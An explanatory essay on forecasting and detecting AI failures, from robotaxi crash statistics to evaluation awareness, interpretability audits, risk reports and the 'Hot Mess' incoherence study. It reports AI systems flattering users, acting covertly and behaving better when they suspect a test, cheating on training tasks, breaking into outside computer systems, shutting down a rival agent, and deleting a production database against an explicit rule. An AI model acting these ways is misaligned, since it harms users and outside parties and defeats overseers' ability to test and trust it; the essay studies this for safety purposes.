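Waymo's robotaxis rely on learned networks for much of their driving. Nobody can predict every steering movement, but the cars' crash rate has become fairly predictable. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars with a benchmark for people driving in the same places. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark.

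In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. People never report about half of their crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies had to report even a scrape on the way into a parking lot. To make the rates comparable, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute went through 736 incidents involving several companies and kept only the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

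A count of 64 crashes is enough for a forecast. If crashes happen independently and conditions stay the same, we can expect roughly 64 more in the next 50 million miles, with a 95% chance of between about 42 and 86. But the overall rate combines cities with very different results. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the institute warned that the sample was small.

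Waymo has since published a much longer record of its own, covering 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55. That implies about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human figure, which includes a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes.

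Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's record, mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died when another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but if this crash counts, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than that, as the data on injuries suggest, but the deaths alone cannot yet show it.

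All of this evidence came from driving on public roads, mostly after the cars had started carrying passengers, and it applies best to the places where they drove. Waymo's cars had a good record on city streets, but in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars dealt with construction sites.

Language models are harder to measure this way. Nobody files a police report when a chatbot gives bad advice, there is no obvious equivalent to a mile of driving, and companies replace their models every few months.

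### When the tests measure the wrong thing

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised foolish plans and encouraged people's anger and doubts. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI's published account of the episode shows that the model did well in its tests before release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, and the company released the model. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the flattery by weakening the main reward, which had kept it in check.

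The flattery was not a rare failure, so the 3/*n* rule does little to explain why the tests missed it. Ten times as many tests of the same sort would have given the same favourable result with smaller error bars. The flattery may even have improved the model's results in the trial with users, since people tend to like being flattered. The few testers who disliked the model's manner had noticed a real problem, but they had only an impression, while the favourable results were numerical.

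*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a later attempt by OpenAI to find failures that nobody has thought to measure. The company used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, with users' permission, for ones in which the user's mood got worse, and to assess whether ChatGPT had caused the change. Conversations of this kind were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

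In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data. The user could have meant a few cells or whole rows. Without checking which, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows and made no backup. The mistake became clear only when the user expressed dismay. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish some work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Someone who read only the first promise might have thought ChatGPT was being helpful.

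Newer models were also better judges. GPT-5 found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than the older reasoning models o3 and o1. But the method relies on users' reactions, so it can miss bad medical advice that a grateful user follows, and it can detect a failure only after it has reached someone.

To catch more problems before release, OpenAI has tried giving a new model real past conversations and checking its replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that this method, called Deployment Simulation, correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time for GPT-5 models. It also uncovered misbehaviour that the usual tests had missed. The method improves on invented test questions, but the conversations show what people asked an earlier model, and people change what they ask when a model improves. For example, someone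 who used a chatbot to draft emails may let its successor send them.

Tests of single replies also can't show what a model will do at the four-hundredth step of a long task. After several incidents with a new model designed for long tasks, OpenAI stopped using it internally and built new tests from the failures. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is some evidence that the tests are useful, but OpenAI could build them only because the failures had already happened.

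### Models that recognise a test

A language model's behaviour can depend on any clue in its input, including clues that it is being tested, whereas a car's brakes do not work better because an inspector is watching. In a post on using real conversations for public evaluation, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give this sensitivity to test clues as one reason to distrust hand-written test prompts.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test does no harm by itself, since a model might behave the same way in tests and in real use.

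Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence later that year that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. They trained the reasoning model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In their tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers added or removed such remarks, it acted covertly less often with them than without them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the experiment cannot show how much.

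This undermines the statistics more than a small sample does. If a model fails once in 100,000 tests that it can recognise as tests, but once in 1,000 real tasks, running more of those tests only gives a more precise estimate of the test failure rate, not the rate in real use.

Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test, and outside organisations have been harmed as a result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems while being tested on their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

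Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have gone online, and found three of the incidents. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it found the fourth in a group of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. No further case of similar seriousness turned up.

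A failure rate means little without a description of the situations it covers. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives a rate of 1 in 47,000 for the first search and 1 in 120 million for the last. Neither figure predicts how often Claude would do such a thing in ordinary use, because most of the 481 million transcripts offered no opportunity to do it and the hacking tests ran without the usual safeguards.

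### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures discards information, because a prompt that almost produced a failure counts the same as one that came nowhere near it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it normally refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by running the same prompt many times or, for one particular answer, calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

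Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and the larger the number of prompts, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm tends to follow a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

They fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten worst prompts in a small test and extend the curve. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is by a third, and the power law makes it shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase:

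| One prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure. The developer could still learn from the forecast that a set of 100,000 prompts probably contains one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

The power law has some theoretical support. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, shows that the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. The researchers assume that a transformed version of the probabilities follows one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution.

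The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they may lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

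A second experiment tested the model's own choices. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different jobs and personalities, then gave the model questions with two possible answers. The bad answer would increase the model's power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no set of instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The simpler method was off by 18 points in those cases.

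Many tiny risks can also add up to a large one. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues could also estimate this combined risk.

The method assumes that the prompts in the test and in real use come from the same source and differ only in number. This assumption fails if an attacker learns from each refusal or if the model can detect that it is being tested. The largest deployments in the experiments contained hundreds of thousands of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to continue to billions, but they could not afford to test that many. Developers also have to decide beforehand which behaviour to test for and be able to recognise it when it occurs.

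### Looking inside the model

Inspection could help detect behaviour that no test has triggered. If engineers knew which internal mechanism produces deception, they could check a model for that mechanism without having to find a prompt that sets it off. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using such inspection to detect most problems in AI models reliably by 2027.

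An experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave some grounds for optimism. They trained a model to do whatever its scoring system was likely to reward, even where the scoring was silly, such as adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The successful teams used interpretability tools but also searched the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

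Interpretability has also helped with the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for components of the model's internal activity that were linked to fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in tests. An ordinary test would have shown only the better behaviour. Together with the "toxic persona" that OpenAI researchers found in misaligned models, this result is among the best evidence that people can find parts of a network that matter for safety and change what those parts do.

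Inspection tools still explain only a small part of what happens in a large model. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A Google DeepMind team reported the same year that sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the "toxic persona" result, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler detector trained directly on examples.

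Results from 2026 are also mixed. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model a wide variety of prompts. Its success also depended a good deal on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was harder to find in models better trained not to confess it.

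Planting faults in a model offers a way to measure progress towards Amodei's goal, since nobody knows how many problems a real model has, or how many would count as "most" of them. Programmers have long used this method with ordinary software. If they plant 20 bugs and testers find 15, the testers have presumably found about three-quarters of the real bugs too. The estimate is only right if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones, which is doubtful for models because researchers plant behaviours that somebody has already thought of.

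*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to the argument in Amodei's essay, argues that this research is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Its most persuasive point is that, although finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence of a problem, failing to find one may only mean that the tools missed it, as they miss much else in the network. The post recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several, which fits the evidence better than Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems. Finding a planted objective in one model, or tracing a quarter of the prompts tried, falls far short of that goal.

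### An outside check on a low-risk forecast

Developers combine tests, inspection and records of past use into an overall judgement before they release a model or use it internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an unusually detailed example. It forecasts a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue ends their makers did not intend. Six months earlier, the company had called the risk "very low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* links the change to behaviour in tests. In one test, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and the model Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

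In the report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, on models it deliberately trained to misbehave, and on tests of its current models. Even if all three claims are wrong, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale.

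METR examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

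That last doubt matters a great deal, because a method that would report low risk in either case provides little evidence. Suppose an outsider starts out 90% sure that the risk is low. Suppose also that an assessment like Anthropic's would find low risk 95% of the time if the risk really is low, and 60% of the time if it is high. After reading the favourable assessment, the outsider should be

(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 93%

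sure, which is hardly more than before. If the assessment missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the figure would be over 99%. The percentages are invented, but they show why METR could agree with the conclusion and still think poorly of the case for it.

An argument that a model is safe because of what it can't do has to be made afresh for each new model. At some point the developer will instead have to show that a model capable of causing a catastrophe would not do so.

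The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and none of their conclusions changed during its checks. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would have concluded.

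METR had much more access to internal data for a separate review in November, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evidence was still not public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

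## The argument from unpredictability to danger

Developers cannot fully predict what their models will do, and tests cannot rule out every unexpected behavior. Concluding that the models are dangerous requires a further argument. Researchers were already debating that argument in 1960, when they disagreed about a machine that played checkers.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. One of his examples was an IBM checkers program that rated each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time, the program stopped playing, reviewed past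 games and changed the weights to fit the games that had ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine works so much faster than a person that it may have finished the job before its makers understand what it is doing. He imagined a factory that a computer runs for maximum production of bottles. The machinery works perfectly, but the owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine in charge of a push-button war. Nobody could train it on real wars of that kind, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on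 points and destroy the country.

In both cases the machine's purpose differs slightly from its owners' purpose, and the owners cannot step in before the damage is done. Wiener advised people who start a machine they cannot interrupt to first make very sure of the purpose they have given it.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into it comes out. In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also wrote. The version in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

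Samuel himself was the loser in Wiener's example, which is consistent with his reply. He had written the rule for changing the weights, so the winning weights followed from his instructions. But he had not known what those weights would be, and if he had, he could have typed them in himself.

The same is true of the goblins in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote the reward for a playful style and the procedure that applied it, so in Samuel's sense the company put the goblins in. But people can put something in, in this sense, without intending or foreseeing it, so Samuel's point is no reassurance about what else may come out. Samuel may also have been right that machines have no will, but that matters less than he thought, because the owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt whether or not the computer has a will.

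For a long time Samuel seemed to be right. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. This was a fair judgment in 1981, when people still wrote nearly all important software by hand. Samuel also quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener attributed the dangers of machines to human "stupidities and shortcomings", so Wiener had evidently changed his mind after that.

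Wiener's account of how learning machines go wrong has held up better than his forecasts. No learning machine has started a war, and Pessimists Archive still counts him among the people whose predictions failed. But when OpenAI added a reward based on users' approval, the change probably helped produce a model that flattered people, and the company understood this only after the release.

### The modern argument

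People now make a similar argument about language models and the systems that may follow them. Assembled from several writers, it runs like this:

1. The makers of a learned system do not know what tendencies training has produced in it.
2. They therefore cannot rule out harmful ones.
3. The system is capable, and many people use it or let it act for them, so a harmful tendency could do a great deal of damage.
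4. Some of that damage would be impossible to undo, so the makers can't rely on finding the problem in use and then correcting it.
5. There is therefore a real risk of grave harm, even though nobody can say what form it would take.

In his 2025 essay, Amodei argues that developers who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. He makes the same point about misuse, since developers can find the tricks that make a model reveal dangerous information only by trial and error, so they never know whether they have found them all. He also admits that this lack of understanding makes it hard to find firm evidence of the risk, and he sympathises both with people who find the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who find them laughable.

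In "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss how little AI developers understand what they make. Their online supplement, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, explains why engineers are indignant when somebody says that nobody understands AI. Engineers do understand the code that runs gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. But that code is not the model, and few engineers ever look at the weights it produces. When developers want a new ability, they get whichever weights happened to work, and no engineer chose them for a reason. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that many assumptions people make about human inventions don't hold for AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book's much stronger claim that life on Earth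 will end if companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than people at everything.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the unpredictability of AI systems to a change in how they are built. In his 2023 *Written Testimony* for a US Senate subcommittee, he said that for most of AI's history researchers designed systems part by part, much as aircraft engineers do. They could largely predict how a system would behave, and usually knew beforehand whether a change would improve it. He said that large trained networks had ended this predictability over the previous decade or so.

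Russell also gives a reason to expect that some of the unknown tendencies will resemble goals. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and people write to achieve things, such as winning votes, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. A model that imitates them well may acquire these aims too, and switch between them as the conversation changes. His example is "Sydney", a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023 it repeatedly told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, even when he tried to change the subject to garden rakes. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five prompts.

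Russell told the senators that language models may be forming objectives and that "we have no way to find out what they are". The second claim is now too strong, because teams of auditors have found objectives that researchers planted in test models. But nobody can list the objectives of a real model, if it has any. In 2026 Russell still said that the designers "really have no idea what it wants", according to Ruwitch's report for the American radio network NPR, *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning of how unpredictable the technology can be*.

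In the later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues only that training produces many strange behaviours, that some of them will be persistent and some destructive, and that the combination becomes more threatening as models become more capable. He denies that AI will inevitably turn against people, or even that first principles make this probable.

One of Amodei's examples is an experiment in which Anthropic told a Claude model not to cheat on training tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated anyway, and then began to misbehave in other ways. Amodei thinks this happened because the model had come to treat itself as a "bad person". The problem went away when Anthropic changed the instructions to say that cheating was welcome, because it would help the company understand its training tasks. Amodei thinks developers can deal with any such problem once they know about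 it, but he worries that there may be a vast number of them, and that some may become evident only when it is too late.

Being unable to rule out harmful tendencies is, on its own, a weak reason for concern. An employer can't rule out that a new accountant is a poisoner, but hires the accountant anyway because poisoners are rare. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that harmful tendencies are common enough to matter. The experiments with insecure code and bad advice provide one, since they show that training can produce broad malice nobody asked for, although training on good advice usually doesn't. These results make the risk more than a bare possibility, but they don't establish how likely it is.

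### When surprise is harmless

The argument fails without the premises about capability and lasting damage. A program that makes up bedtime stories may surprise its makers on every page, but a surprise can improve the story, and a parent can skip a page that is too frightening. If somebody connects the same model to a hospital's prescription system, its output is no harder to predict, but an unexpected output can kill a patient.

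Good average performance doesn't limit how bad the surprises can be. Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble. The only harm in this case is a lost game, but a similar weakness could do much more harm in a system that people trust because of its excellent record.

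### Failures that come together

A failure rate that nobody knows can be worse than one that everybody knows, even if both lead to the same expected number of failures. Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs to do and a choice of two systems. The familiar system fails in 0.1% of uses. The new system is probably flawless, but there is a 1% chance that training has given it a hidden flaw, in which case it fails in 10% of uses. The expected number of failures is

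familiar system: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

new system: 0.01 × (1,000 × 0.10) = 1

Yet the two systems would give the company very different experiences:

| | Familiar system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures at all | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 50 failures | practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 1 failure | 10 failures |

The new system will probably do better than the familiar one, but if it goes wrong, it produces about 100 failures at once. If each failure costs the same amount of money and the costs add up, a company that can easily afford 100 failures has no reason to prefer either system. It should prefer the familiar one if 100 failures at once are more than 100 times as harmful as one. For example, a hospital that can treat one poisoned patient may not be able to treat 100 on the same afternoon.

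The hidden flaw should at least be easy to find. A system that fails 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tests without a failure, so 50 clean tests reduce the chance that the new system is flawed from 1% to about 1 in 19,000. If the jobs come one at a time, a flawed system will typically fail within the first ten or so, and the company can stop using it. The concentrated harm is a serious danger only if the tests don't reveal the flaw or the failures come faster than people can react.

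Ordinary tests can miss a learned system's failures, as they would have missed those of the insecure-code model that misbehaved only in response to a trigger. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at the same time, all with the same weights and the same flaws. Wiener's point about speed applies here, because if an operator needs an hour to notice the first failure, many more may already have happened.

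Models from different companies may even share flaws. Amodei argues that AI companies train their models by broadly similar methods, which may fail in a correlated way, whereas people vary enormously. He makes this point in reply to those who expect many AI systems to keep one another in check, as people do. If each of 1,000 companies had a system with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, about ten companies would have a flawed system at any time, and the other 990 could help them. If all 1,000 systems shared the same possible flaw, there would be a 99% chance that none of them had it and a 1% chance that all of them did.

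### Erratic errors and wrong goals

A flawed system may make a different mistake each time or always err in the same direction. Suppose someone asks a travel agent's AI for a cheap flight to Boston. An erratic system might book a flight to Austin one day and two seats to Boston the next, while a system that has learned to maximise commission books the most expensive flight to Boston every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of error is more typical of language models. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The title comes from an earlier theory that more intelligent entities, such as people and large organisations, tend to be less consistent in what they pursue. The study uses a standard formula from statistics:

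error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence:

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0. Its variance is 9, which gives it the same error but an incoherence of 1.

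The team normally ran each model at least 30 times on every question. The models, all from 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, for which the team used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. In other tasks, the models repaired real software, and the team recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed. The team also asked questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different reply to one of these nearly every time.

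For every model and type of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could have explained this, and the researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

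Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions, and on easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed as inconsistent as before or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

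Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, incoherence (variance as a share of their sum) is 80%. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 1 and the incoherence to 50%, and averaging sixteen cuts them to 0.25 and 20%. This works well for exam questions. It is less useful for an agent that makes payments, because the agent can't repeat a payment and average the results.

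Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry that developers will train bad goals into a system by mistakenly choosing a bad reward, and they think this problem deserves relatively more attention.

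Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to both the measure and the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that incoherence is measured as a share of the error, whatever the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 therefore counts as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the study's authors accepted the point about the broken model but thought the nearly perfect one was a good system to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between runs. The team also agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts and that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and they revised their summary.

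The scatter in the reasoning-length result may also come from the questions rather than the models. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can lead to more. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three faults with different causes and remedies.

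More seriously, the study did not measure whether the errors within a single attempt fit together, a gap the team acknowledged in the discussion. If 100 copies of an agent each stole money, patiently and skilfully, for a different cause, the destinations of the money would vary widely and most of the error would count as variance. But each copy would be steadily pursuing a wrong goal, and the variety would do little to reduce the harm to its victims.

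RobertM also complained that the paper assumes that models don't deceive on purpose. The author replied that a deceptive model would show up as biased, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the measurements include cases where it produces that outcome. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would show no bias in those tests.

The study is good evidence that when models from 2025 failed at long tasks, they tended to fail in a different way each time. It counts against the idea that most of their errors served one fixed aim. It is much weaker evidence about future models, because companies are working hard to make them dependable over long tasks. Amodei writes that models' long-term coherence increases as they become more capable. This is compatible with the study's finding, because a model may fail less often while a larger share of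 its remaining errors is erratic.

### When the outcome is all too predictable

A capable system with a wrong goal can be dangerous because its outcome is predictable. A chess player facing a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can predict losing, as Vinge's principle implies. In Wiener's factory, anyone who knew the computer's instructions could have predicted the mountain of bottles. A more capable computer would have bankrupted the owner sooner by finding cheaper glass and renting more warehouses.

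Yudkowsky and Soares argue only partly from unpredictability. They hold that engineers cannot choose what a trained system will pursue, yet they predict the outcome. Both claims can be true if most possible goals lead to the same outcome. The usual argument for this, as Amodei describes it, is that gaining power helps with almost any task. A model trained on many different tasks may therefore learn to seek power in general, and then do so in the real world at people's expense.

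Amodei thinks people who make this argument mistake a vague idea about incentives for a proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found a range of humanlike motives and characters in their models. He adds that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong.

If he is right, unpredictability counts against confident pessimists as well as confident optimists. Someone who believes that nobody can foresee what a model will learn from millions of training tasks can't also be sure that it will learn to seek power. Power-seeking is still possible, but so are many other outcomes. Amodei suggests, for example, that a model might conclude from its reading that it is a character in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

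### A deleted database

Much smaller accidents show that people can predict a kind of failure without predicting the particular case. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a Utah company that makes software for firms that rent out luxury and exotic cars. In April 2026 he asked an AI tool to find out why the test version of his website no longer matched the public one. Ruwitch reports that the tool went beyond the test version and deleted the company's entire production database, which held the live records. Crane found out about the deletion, which took three days to fix, when his customers started texting him. People were arriving to collect their cars, and the rental firms didn't know who they were or what they had booked.

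Crane had given the tool a rule against doing anything destructive. When he asked what had happened, the tool acknowledged the rule and admitted breaking it, but did not explain why. A language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the actual cause.

People could safely predict that an AI agent with the power to delete live data would eventually delete some that its owner needed, even though nobody could have said at which company or on what day. Suppose that such an agent makes this kind of mistake once in 10,000 jobs. A firm that gives it 20 jobs a day will wait 500 days on average for the first mistake, and may well come to trust the agent in the meantime. If 5,000 firms do the same, there will be about ten such mistakes a day among them.

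The forecast is enough to act on. A recent backup that the agent can't reach limits the damage from a deletion, whatever the reason for it. Not giving the agent the password to the live database works even better. A written rule protects much less, because it depends on the same unpredictable system it is supposed to restrain.

One deletion is not enough to tell whether the fault was erratic or consistent. Crane would have had to rerun the job many times from the same starting point to find out, as Hägele and colleagues did with their questions. The fault would look erratic if the tool deleted the database in one run out of 30, and consistent if it did so in all 30. In the second case, a single rehearsal on a copy would have revealed the fault.

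That summer, AI companies reported that some of their models had gone beyond the limits of their tests and broken into other computer systems.

### Containing what nobody understands

Passwords and backups work even if nobody knows why a system fails. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that limits on the use of AI, together with a society that can withstand failures and recover from them, can contain systems that nobody fully understands. Their reply addresses the premises about wide use and irreversible damage, and does not depend on making models easier to understand.

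Ethan Zuckerman's 2025 Prospect column, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, describes the main comparison in Narayanan and Kapoor's paper. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to transform most fields, however quickly the models improve. One reason is that organisations are careful where mistakes have serious consequences. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it has often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

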